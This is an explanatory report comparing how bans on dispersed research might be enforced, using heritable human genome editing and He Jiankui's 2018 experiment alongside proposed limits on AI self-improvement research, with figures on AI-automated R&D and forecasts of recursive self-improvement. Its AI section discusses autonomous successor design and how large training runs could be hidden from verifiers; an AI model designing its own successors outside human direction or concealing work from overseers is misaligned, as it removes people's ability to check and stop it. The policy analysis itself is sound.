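# Enforcing bans on research that is cheap and dispersed: germline editing and AI self-improvement

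## What would a ban on a kind of research have to do?

A research ban forbids a kind of investigation and penalizes those who do it. A moratorium is a pause intended to be temporary, and it may rest on law or only on voluntary agreement. Scientists and governments have tried both on work they judged too dangerous or too objectionable to allow. The best-documented modern case is the rule against making gene-edited babies, which the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui broke in 2018. Since 2025, some researchers, campaigners and legislators have asked for limits on artificial intelligence (AI), some of which would cover research that makes AI systems better at building AI systems. In both fields, small groups in many countries can do at least some of the work with modest equipment.

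A ban on a kind of research has to do three things. It has to define the forbidden experiments clearly enough that both a scientist and a judge can tell them from similar permitted ones. It has to provide a way to detect violations, preferably before the results are irreversible. Finally, it has to provide a way to stop the work or punish the people who did it.

These tasks depend on one another. Inspectors cannot look for an activity that the law describes only vaguely, and a penalty deters little if nobody expects to be caught. In the simplest model of deterrence, a person who stands to gain G from breaking a rule holds back only if p × F exceeds G, where p is the probability of detection and F is the person's loss if punished. If p falls from one in two to one in fifty, F has to rise 25-fold to deter as well as before, and fines and prison terms cannot be increased that much.

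Uranium enrichment is easier to restrict. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a weapon typically needs around 90 percent. To reach that level, a state passes uranium gas through thousands of fast centrifuges made of special alloys or carbon fibre that few firms sell. A ban can set a limit on the degree of enrichment, which inspectors can estimate from particles they wipe off a surface. The plant's large buildings and purchases of parts make it easier to detect, and other governments can cut off its supplies. Even so, Iran kept its plant at Natanz secret until an opposition group in exile exposed it in 2002.

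A ban is much harder to enforce on small laboratories. Editing an embryo takes a microscope with fine manipulators, an incubator and some reagents, and fertility clinics already own most of the equipment. A small computer cluster is hardly easier to notice. Sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, fit into two servers. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The same incubators are used for ordinary fertility treatment, and the same chips run weather models, so a ban has to restrict what people do with the equipment, which is harder to see than the equipment itself. Inspectors face thousands of possible sites, and if an authority closes one, the same work may continue in a country where it has no power.

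### Editing genes that children inherit

Biologists adapted CRISPR, the tool that made gene editing cheap, from a bacterial defence against viruses. A short piece of RNA guides a protein, most often Cas9, to a matching stretch of DNA about twenty letters long, and the protein cuts it. The cell then repairs the cut, often imperfectly, which can disable the gene. If researchers supply a template, the cell sometimes copies their chosen sequence into the gene. Older tools needed a newly engineered protein for each target, whereas CRISPR needs only a new guide, which a laboratory can order cheaply. The protein can cut in the wrong place, and an edited embryo can end up with the change in only some of its cells.

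Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo and then using it to start a pregnancy, so that descendants can inherit the change. Edits to a patient's blood or liver cells are not passed on. Embryo editing research stops before pregnancy, and many countries allow it. The lab work for research and for heritable editing can look identical until somebody transfers the embryo to a womb. Lawmakers can therefore draw a fairly clear line at the transfer, but an inspector who visits the day before it may see nothing illegal.

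### AI research that improves AI

AI self-improvement research, in the broad sense, is any research that yields better ways of building general-purpose AI, while the narrow sense covers only the research that AI systems carry out themselves. The most extreme form is recursive self-improvement. *When AI builds itself*, an essay published by the AI company Anthropic (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026), defines this as a system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". It is called recursive because a successor that is a better AI researcher can design the next system faster or better, and so on. Favaro and Clark wrote that AI had not reached this point and that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable.

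Two ingredients matter most for what a ban could reach: computing power (compute) and algorithmic progress. Engineers measure compute as the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run (FLOP) or as the capacity of the chips. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute. In a video for investors that Willison (2026) transcribed, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown explained that effective compute is physical capacity multiplied by the "compute multipliers" that researchers discover. If a model of a certain intelligence takes 100 units of compute to train, a fourfold multiplier reduces that to 25. Brown says that multipliers stack, so a second fourfold discovery would reduce it to about 6.

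A cap on physical compute therefore becomes less effective as methods improve, which is the main reason to consider banning research as well as large training runs. Scher and Abecassis's draft treaty includes both. They consider the limit on training verifiable because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. In that respect a large training run resembles the enrichment plant, whereas a new training method, which may start as an idea and a few hundred lines of code, is closer to the small laboratory. Favaro and Clark are more pessimistic about large runs, which they call far easier to conceal than missile silos.

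### How much of this work AI already does

By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. Google DeepMind put AI's share of its code changes at 91.3 percent as of September, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). But only 11.9 percent of DeepMind's requests to merge code went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the rest, people set the direction, corrected the model repeatedly or rewrote core parts by hand.

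OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour. Yet humans had intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

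AI models can now beat people at some kinds of experiment when given a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about three times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026.

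Another Anthropic trial came closer to real research. A team of agents had to work out how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Still, many university groups could afford $18,000, though they could not train the model behind the agents.

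Humans still choose what to work on, and there is less evidence on how quickly that is changing. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 51 percent of the time for the November 2025 model and 64 percent for the April 2026 one. This test favored the models because it used only moments when the researcher had made a misstep. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 percent of the time.

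METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, finds a similar split. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Results are weaker on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

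Whether all this speeds up AI progress is a separate question, and the answer differs between laboratories. Staff impressions are a poor guide. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was a fourfold gain in output, which the company thought too high. METR (2026) had doubts about the sample size and framing of another Anthropic survey. In November, METR published a more direct estimate for Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at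 Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. A few weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) uses the phrase to cover AI that helps scientists design and debug its successors, a much looser definition than Favaro and Clark's.

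Forecasts therefore vary. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60 percent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised their forecast after METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they now forecast that in 2027 AI will be so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. Naam thinks such forecasts rest on the wrong data, as he writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). At an 80 percent success rate, extrapolations from METR's measure give task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal records show, and 41 times longer than Google's.

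The narrow sense of AI self-improvement research is currently hard to write into a ban. It would cover routine work at several companies if it included AI that helps human researchers, but nothing that any of them has reported if it required AI to work with no human direction.

### Who has proposed limits

Four proposals have shaped the debate. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks, until scientists agree that it is safe and the public wants it. In November the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published the draft treaty by Scher and Abecassis's team. The United States and China would lead the treaty. Anthropic published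 Favaro and Clark's essay in June 2026. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* noted that the full text was not yet public that day.

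In Anthropic's essay, Favaro and Clark want the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, but they do not call for a ban. They expect that Anthropic would use the option if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, described this as "urging an industrywide pause". Scientific American was closer to the text when it wrote that companies "should be ready to slow down". The difference matters because the option requires a way to check on rivals before anyone stops, while a ban is an order to stop.

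Favaro and Clark disagree with Scher and colleagues about which danger is worse. Favaro and Clark fear that a badly designed slowdown would let the least cautious developers catch up and leave everyone less safe. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up useful AI, end the United States' lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they prefer it to a race that they think could end in extinction.

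Most of these proposals also target a product, superintelligence, or the development of advanced AI in general. Only MIRI's draft expressly restricts research into algorithms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a narrower proposal on 30 November, Huxiu reports. He asked Congress for a cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use a newly trained breakthrough model for research on the next generation. In the terms used for research rules, this is a short, legally binding moratorium. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown together with mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

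OpenAI is still building an automated researcher, which it argues could also work on AI safety and build defences against dangerous systems. But it concedes that it does not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and says it will slow or stop work that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for limits on superintelligence that would rise step by step, according to Huxiu. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard opposes trying to slow self-improvement research and wants it open to as many people as possible. In a thread that Willison quotes, he says a company that wants a slowdown and has the best model should bar itself from using that model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Anthropic had just done nearly the reverse by quietly making its new Claude Fable 5 less effective at helping outsiders build frontier models, a policy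 it walked back after researchers protested.

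## What had scientists agreed not to do with human embryos, and how binding was it?

When He Jiankui announced his experiment in November 2018, leading scientists had agreed for three years that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. They had not agreed on how long the restriction should last or who could lift it, and they had no power to punish anyone who ignored it. The Chinese government also had rules, but one set carried no penalty and the other carried only a small fine.

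### The summits and the ten conditions

The dispute began when a team under Huang Junjiu at Sun Yat-sen University used CRISPR on human embryos to edit HBB, the gene behind the blood disease beta-thalassaemia. The embryos, which hospitals had discarded, were abnormally fertilized and could not have become children. This was embryo editing research, and the team did not intend a pregnancy, but it showed that heritable genome editing was no longer a distant prospect.

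In The Hastings Center's *Scientists Disagree About the Ethics and Governance of Human Germline Editing*, Françoise Baylis and Marcy Darnovsky trace the later split to two articles from March 2015. In one, researchers who edit somatic cells, body cells that do not pass DNA to children, suggested a voluntary moratorium on modifying the human germline (eggs, sperm and embryos), partly because they feared that medical uses would lead to enhancement. In the other, a group convened by Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, also thought heritable editing premature, but they avoided the word "moratorium" and hoped discussion would identify responsible uses, "if any". UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium the same year, according to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*.

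In December 2015 the US National Academies of Sciences and of Medicine, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held an international summit in Washington. The organizing committee, chaired by David Baltimore, concluded in *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) that it would be "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing" until researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Clinical use included trials as well as treatment. Research on editing embryos could continue, provided nobody used the modified cells to establish a pregnancy.

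The committee set no end date and asked only for regular review. It set no penalties, and it acknowledged that each nation has the authority to regulate activities under its jurisdiction.

The two US academies, private institutions that advise the government, went further in February 2017. The National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017), their study committee's report, concluded that trials of heritable genome editing "might be permitted" after much more research, and set ten conditions. Four of them limited what doctors could edit. Doctors could edit a gene only to prevent a serious disease or condition, when there was no reasonable alternative and convincing evidence showed that the gene caused the disease or strongly predisposed people to it. They could change the gene only to a version that is common in the population and associated with ordinary health.

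The other six concerned the conduct of the trial and what came after it:

- credible data on risks and benefits
- rigorous oversight of participants' health and safety during the trial
- plans to follow the children and their descendants over several generations
- as much transparency as patients' privacy allows
- continued reassessment of benefits and risks, with public participation
- reliable safeguards against extension to other uses

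This list asks only for public input, not the broad societal consensus required in 2015. The committee also conceded that terms such as "reasonable alternatives" and "serious disease or condition" are "necessarily vague", so different societies, doctors and patients would interpret them differently. For example, most couples who carry a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one, but it is a matter of judgment whether that is a reasonable alternative for people who object to discarding embryos or have few to choose from. The committee noted that opponents of heritable editing might conclude that the conditions were strict enough to prevent all trials, but He Jiankui later claimed that his experiment had met them.

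Few other bodies had gone as far as the US committee, and most of the ethics statements compared in *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* opposed heritable editing for the time being. But the committee was influential, and it held that "caution does not mean prohibition", according to the National Academies' press release for its report, *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Human Genome Editing Could Be Allowed* (2017).

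The second summit met in Hong Kong in November 2018, just as He's claim became public. Baltimore again chaired the organizing committee, which wrote in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) that clinical use "remains irresponsible at this time". The committee also said it was time to define a "translational pathway", the steps and standards for moving from laboratory work to trials in patients.

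The committee called He's procedure irresponsible and contrary to international norms. It said the medical need was insufficient, the study was poorly designed, the participants were inadequately protected and the whole process was secretive. It recommended an independent assessment to verify the claim but could not order one. Its proposals for the future included "enforceable standards of professional behavior".

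### The law in 2018

Many countries already had laws against what He Jiankui did. Araki and Ishii (2014) surveyed 39 countries in *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* and found that 29 banned modification of the human germline, 25 through legislation and four through guidelines. Nine had ambiguous rules, and the United States restricted the practice without banning it. The scientists who called for a moratorium in 2019 said about 30 nations had direct or indirect prohibitions (Los Angeles Times, 2019).

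*Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts a 2020 survey by Baylis and colleagues, which found relevant policies in 96 of the 106 countries they checked. Seventy countries had clear policies against heritable editing, and none allowed it.

The scope of some of these laws was unclear. Belgium, Canada, Sweden and three other countries banned germline modification on the grounds that offspring may inherit the modified gene or that the change may impair the embryo. Araki and Ishii thought it uncertain whether such a law would cover an edit that restores the ordinary version of a gene, since a lawyer could argue that the resulting embryo is normal. A later survey of 18 countries found that some bans had exceptions and that other rules were too vague for researchers to know what they could do.

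The American prohibition was indirect. A clinical trial needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and since December 2015 Congress had barred the agency from spending federal money to review any trial involving an embryo with a heritable modification. The FDA could not approve a trial without reviewing it, so the rule effectively banned these trials for anyone who applied for permission. Congress had attached the rule to a spending law, however, so it could expire.

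Article 13 of the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine allows changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of descendants. Hildt (2016), in *Human Germline Interventions*, cites Article 13 as evidence of a broad Western consensus. The convention binds only the states that ratify it, and China was not one of them. Some countries also had national laws with long prison terms. Liu (2020), in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, gives maximum terms of 10 years in the United Kingdom and 20 in France for conduct similar to He Jiankui's.

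The Library of Congress' *On Gene Edited Babies* describes two relevant sets of Chinese rules. In 2003 China's science and health ministries issued ethics guidelines for research on human embryonic stem cells. Scientists could genetically modify embryos and grow them for up to 14 days, but they could not implant them in a person or an animal. This ban was as clear as any in the Western statements, but the guidelines contained no penalties.

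The other rules, from 2001, governed assisted reproduction. Only approved medical institutions could offer it, and they had to follow technical standards that prohibited genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction. According to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, the health ministry had tightened its standards in 2003 after a conference abstract reported a pregnancy from an embryo made by transferring a nucleus between eggs. An institution that broke the 2001 rules could be fined up to 30,000 yuan, about $4,300, and the people responsible faced administrative punishment. Prosecution was possible in principle, but the criminal code had no offence of making gene-edited babies, so lawyers had to look for a general crime that might fit, such as endangering public safety or practising medicine illegally.

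A $4,300 fine would hardly have deterred a scientist who expected an experiment to bring fame, even if detection had been certain. The guidelines left ethical review to a committee within the researcher's own institution. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) cites a Chinese medical professor's criticism that members of such committees often held several other posts in the same institution and had no relevant training. The national and regional ethics committees above them only advised on policy.

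### A moratorium or a path to responsible use

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in the journal *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable genome editing. The lead author was Eric Lander, then head of the Broad Institute, and his co-signatories included two pioneers of CRISPR, Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier. They asked governments, rather than individual scientists, to pledge not to allow such editing for a fixed period, and suggested that "five years might be appropriate". After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, took part in an open international assessment and had broad support at home. Embryo editing research and the editing of somatic cells would continue.

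The pledge would be voluntary. "You can enforce by international opprobrium," Lander told the reporter Jon Cohen (*New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists*, 2019). Francis Collins, director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), wanted the moratorium to take effect immediately and described this as the US government's position, according to Axios' *NIH and experts call for global moratorium on editing human embryos* (2019).

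Lander and another signatory, the biochemist Paul Berg, had served on the 2015 summit committee with Baltimore and Doudna. All four had accepted that clinical use would be irresponsible, but Baltimore opposed the moratorium and Doudna declined to sign. Baltimore and Berg had also helped organize the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists proposed limits on their own early genetic engineering. The presidents of the US academies and the Royal Society did not endorse the call for a moratorium either. They shared the concerns behind it in the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019), but announced an international commission to define criteria for judging proposed trials.

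Baltimore called the disagreement "largely a semantic issue" in Science News' *A Nobel Prize winner argues banning CRISPR babies won't work*, but it was also about who decides and what happens if nobody does. Baylis and Darnovsky make the best case for stopping first. They argue that looking for safety criteria means assuming heritable editing will go ahead once scientists meet them, without asking whether a society wants it at all. They point to an editorial in *Science* after He's announcement, in which the presidents of three academies, two American and one Chinese, called for "broad scientific consensus" where the 2015 committee had required a societal one. An explicit pause keeps heritable editing off limits until a wider public has had time to debate it. Lander also wanted countries to declare their plans openly, so that none could start in secret.

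Baltimore's case for a path is that the rules should stay flexible and that some families might benefit. Some couples cannot easily have a healthy child genetically related to them both. If editing becomes safe enough to help them, a rule that people have come to regard as fixed may stay in place after the reasons for it are gone. In BioSpace's *Leading Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Specific Types of CRISPR Editing*, George Daley, the dean of Harvard Medical School, asked who would decide when to end a moratorium and whether it would encourage legislators to pass harsher bans. Doudna did not want to "drive people into hiding". According to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*, she preferred strict regulation to a moratorium with no pathway to responsible use.

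Some of these objections don't apply well to the proposal. Getz and Dellaire reply in The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* that the proposed moratorium was temporary and would leave time for the open discussion Doudna wanted. The proposal also included a procedure for countries that wished to go ahead, so it did offer some path forward. Daley's question is harder to answer, because five years might not be enough to reach a consensus and the signatories had no way to make governments agree on an extension.

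Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) warn in *Germline genome editing* that countries that join a moratorium may lose researchers to places with looser rules. They expect a treaty to work little better, because states can refuse to sign or later withdraw, and the science may have moved on by the time negotiators finish. They would prefer that scientists and other specialists develop a consensus that changes with the evidence, with laws to follow once it has matured.

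BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* reports that Sarah Norcross, director of a British charity that promotes public understanding of genetics, thought a moratorium would not have stopped He, because he had acted secretly and against a clear consensus. She was probably right, but someone working in secret can ignore a regulated pathway just as easily. Neither the supporters of a moratorium nor the supporters of a regulated pathway had proposed inspections. Jin-Soo Kim, a member of the 2018 summit committee, thought that investigating He thoroughly and punishing him appropriately would do more to prevent a repetition.

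The wording still makes some difference to enforcement. If a rule allows an experiment under vague conditions, a violator can claim to have met them, and critics then have to argue about what counts as a serious disease or a reasonable alternative. Under a moratorium with an end date, they only need to show that someone transferred an edited embryo before that date.

For some years the institutions moved towards setting out how heritable editing could be used clinically. The academies' commission published 11 recommendations in 2020 on how countries might supervise such use. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research changed its classification of heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted".

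### What a profession can withhold

"Science does not have a president, prime minister, or pope," the law professor Henry Greely writes in *CRISPR'd Babies* (2019). Its leaders cannot fine or imprison anyone, but they control much of what a scientist needs for a career.

Funding is the most direct of these controls because withholding it can stop a project before it begins. In April 2015 Collins announced that the NIH would not pay for any use of gene editing in human embryos, according to AAMC's *NIH Issues Statement Reiterating Ban*. China's main public science fund also refuses to pay for heritable editing. But the Center for Genetics and Society's *NIH Statement on Gene Editing Highlights Need for Stronger US Stance* points out that the American rules do not prevent private funding. Baltimore told Science News that embryo research was going ahead in the United States with private money.

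Journals can refuse to publish, but only after the experiment is done, and the author can simply submit elsewhere. *Nature* and *Science* rejected Huang's 2015 embryo paper, but *Protein & Cell* published it, and *Nature* then named Huang one of the year's important scientific figures. Huang had used discarded embryos and broken no rule against starting a pregnancy, so *Nature* was not rewarding a violation. Still, an ambitious researcher could reasonably have concluded that being first would bring recognition as well as criticism.

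Universities can dismiss people and colleagues can stop working with them, which can end a career. For most academics, that is a much greater loss than $4,300. But these penalties work only if somebody finds out and speaks up, and they matter less to a person who has independent money or expects to be judged more kindly in the future. When the 2019 call appeared, *Nature*'s editors suggested creating a way for scientists to flag potentially dangerous research and an open registry of approved experiments on embryos, eggs and sperm. A registry helps outsiders follow people who register, but not those who intend to break the rules.

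Voluntary standards can still become nearly compulsory. Kaan and colleagues cite the ethics requirements of leading medical journals, which hundreds of other journals have adopted, and the international guidelines for good clinical practice, which most technologically advanced countries have written into their own drug rules. Companies have to satisfy drug regulators to sell a medicine, and researchers have to satisfy editors to publish. Heritable editing has no such approval process, so someone who does it secretly loses nothing by ignoring voluntary standards.

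In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry association, called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. According to ISCT (2025), they did so because the editing had not been proven safe, it had too few medical uses given the alternatives, and there was no ethical consensus on it. In the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), Bruce Levine, a former ISCT president, said that the tools to make it safe would not be available for at least ten years.

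The three groups wanted stronger legal prohibitions, no academic or financial rewards for researchers who went ahead, and restricted access to the necessary equipment and materials. Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing* reports that they also proposed denying patents on the technology and withdrawing funding from violators. No earlier statement in this series had described penalties in such detail. But BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* says the call had no legal force and was meant to guide national legislatures. Most of the measures need governments, patent offices or suppliers to cooperate.

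Researchers associated with the same Alliance had warned against germline editing in 2015. Many of the organizations' members develop treatments that edit somatic cells, and a scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in those treatments too. This commercial interest helps explain why an industry association would ask for a ban on part of its own technology, though it does not make the safety argument wrong.

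Six months later they repeated the call because of news reports that companies hoped to commercialize heritable editing. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) asked regulators, funders, journal editors and scientific societies to deny legitimacy to anyone working outside the established rules, and called for international cooperation against medical tourism. A company with private investors, selling to prospective parents, can do without grants, academic posts and journal articles. But it needs embryologists and a fertility clinic willing to transfer the edited embryo, and countries that license clinics can close one that performs the transfer.

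## How did He Jiankui break the rule, who knew, and how was it found out?

He Jiankui needed fertility clinics too, and he got access to several partly by hiding his purpose from some of their staff. A physicist by training, he had earned a doctorate in biophysics under Michael Deem at Rice University in Houston, then spent a year at Stanford with Stephen Quake, a specialist in DNA sequencing. In 2012 he took a post at the Southern University of Science and Technology, a new university in Shenzhen. Neither he nor Deem had experience running clinical trials, according to Marchione (2018), in *First gene-edited babies claimed in China*.

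### The experiment

There is no public figure for the experiment's cost. Jon Cohen's account in Science, *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’ behind the world’s first*, reports that He Jiankui received about $6 million in start-up money from the Peacock Plan, one of several Chinese programmes to bring researchers home, and launched a sequencing company, Direct Genomics. A recruitment programme also paid for part of the embryo research, according to the Associated Press' *Gene-editing Chinese scientist kept much of his work secret*. But provincial investigators said he had raised the money himself, according to Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019). If they were right, refusing him public grants would not have stopped him.

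A draft paper on the twins lists only ten authors, according to MIT Technology Review's *China's CRISPR babies* (2019). Most were from He Jiankui's laboratory, and the others were Deem and the director of an AIDS support network. In a 2017 talk, He Jiankui had described earlier experiments on mice, monkeys and more than 300 human embryos, according to a news story by Antonio Regalado reprinted in The Open Notebook's *Storygram*.

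He Jiankui wanted to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells, in embryos whose fathers had HIV. Some people, mostly of northern European descent, carry a mutation that deletes 32 DNA letters from the gene and makes them highly resistant to the virus. The edit was meant to protect the children from infection later in life. The fathers were unlikely to infect them even without the edit, because technicians would wash the virus out of the sperm before fertilization.

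According to the investigators, He Jiankui began organizing the project in June 2016. In March 2017 he applied to HarMoniCare, a hospital in Shenzhen, for ethics approval, and seven members of its ethics committee appeared to have signed the form. After the scandal broke, the hospital said the committee had never met to discuss the application and somebody had probably forged the signatures. The investigators also called the certificate a fake, and He pleaded guilty to forging ethics documents, according to a New York Times report cited in The Rice Thresher's *Rice Ph.D graduate known as ‘CRISPR Baby’ scientist sentenced to three years* (2020).

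The claim of forgery is therefore well supported, but the hospital may have known more than it admitted. Lin Zhitong, the committee's chair and a former director of Direct Genomics, defended the project to the Associated Press before the scandal, saying, "We think this is ethical." Even a genuine approval would have been odd, since HarMoniCare was not one of the four hospitals that He Jiankui said had provided embryos or carried out the pregnancy attempts.

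He Jiankui found patients through Baihualin, an AIDS advocacy group in Beijing. On 10 June 2017 two couples came to his university for a 50-minute meeting, where he and a colleague went through the consent forms with them. Both couples agreed, and six more joined later. The forms described the project as "AIDS vaccine development", and the couples were to get free fertility treatment. That was a strong inducement, because China did not allow people with HIV to use assisted reproduction. The investigators said he got round this rule by having other people take the blood tests in the volunteers' place.

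The team made each embryo by injecting a single washed sperm into an egg, and then added the CRISPR tool. Three to five days later, they removed a few cells and checked them for edits. By He Jiankui's count, 16 of 22 embryos carried an edit, and the team used 11 embryos in six transfer attempts before one led to the twins. Couples could choose to use edited or unedited embryos.

Some of the medical staff who looked after the women did not know about the editing. They thought they were assisting with ordinary in vitro fertilization (IVF), plus a step that mapped the embryos' genomes, according to Qin Jinzhou, an embryologist in He Jiankui's laboratory who injected the CRISPR tool in some of the attempts. He Jiankui and Deem told Marchione that they had not told staff about the editing because they wanted to keep the participants' HIV status private. Jeanne O'Brien, a fertility doctor who read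 the draft paper for MIT Technology Review, pointed out that IVF follows the same steps and timetable with or without editing. She thought He Jiankui needed only "a willing embryologist" to add CRISPR at fertilization.

One woman gave birth to twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, in October 2018. Another was in early pregnancy when the story broke, and a Chinese court later confirmed the birth of a third child. Of the other six couples, one withdrew and five did not conceive. Neither twin has the natural 32-letter deletion. One has new mutations in both copies of CCR5, and the other has them in only one copy, so she can still catch HIV. Several scientists who saw the data thought at least one twin was a mosaic, with different edits in different cells.

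Besides cheap equipment, the experiment needed a fertility clinic to collect eggs and transfer embryos, embryologists skilled enough to do the injections, and women willing to carry the pregnancies. He had embryologists in his own laboratory but relied on hospitals and an advocacy group for the rest. Any of these people could have refused or asked questions, so he used a forged certificate, substitute blood samples and partial secrecy to prevent this.

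In 2018 He Jiankui hired Ryan Ferrell, an American public relations specialist, to work for him full time. They planned to announce the births a month or two after the Hong Kong summit, with a journal article and an exclusive Associated Press story appearing together, and they prepared videos for YouTube. A university poll of 4,700 Chinese people, which Regalado says He Jiankui commissioned, found that more than 60 percent favored legalizing edited children if the aim was to treat or prevent disease.

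### The people who knew

Ferrell later listed about five dozen people outside the study who had known or suspected what He Jiankui was doing before it became public. Cohen reported the list in Science. Ferrell was a publicist who still worked part-time for He Jiankui's wife, but emails and interviews support important parts of the list. It includes at least one Chinese politician, a Nobel laureate, business executives and people who wrote the 2017 National Academies report. The Harvard geneticist George Church, who was not on the list, said that He Jiankui had "an awful lot of company" for a supposed rogue.

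Quake was one of the first to know about the experiment. Quake says he discouraged it and, when He Jiankui, his former student, ignored him, urged him to get proper ethical approval. In April 2018 He Jiankui emailed him that a woman was pregnant. Quake replied, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" According to people who knew of their exchanges, Quake advised him that autumn to submit the work to *Nature* and to hold back the announcement until a journal had published it. Quake later said he did not approve of what He Jiankui had done.

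Craig Mello, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering a way to silence genes, received the same news that month and objected to the experiment. Mello wrote that He Jiankui was risking the child's health and that "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this". Mello remained a scientific adviser to Direct Genomics for eight more months, according to *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* (Choi and Marchione, 2019), which drew on emails that the Associated Press obtained under a public records law. In November, He Jiankui emailed Mello to thank him for suggestions on a medical argument that appears in the draft paper. Mello's spokesman said Mello had never given advice on how to write the paper.

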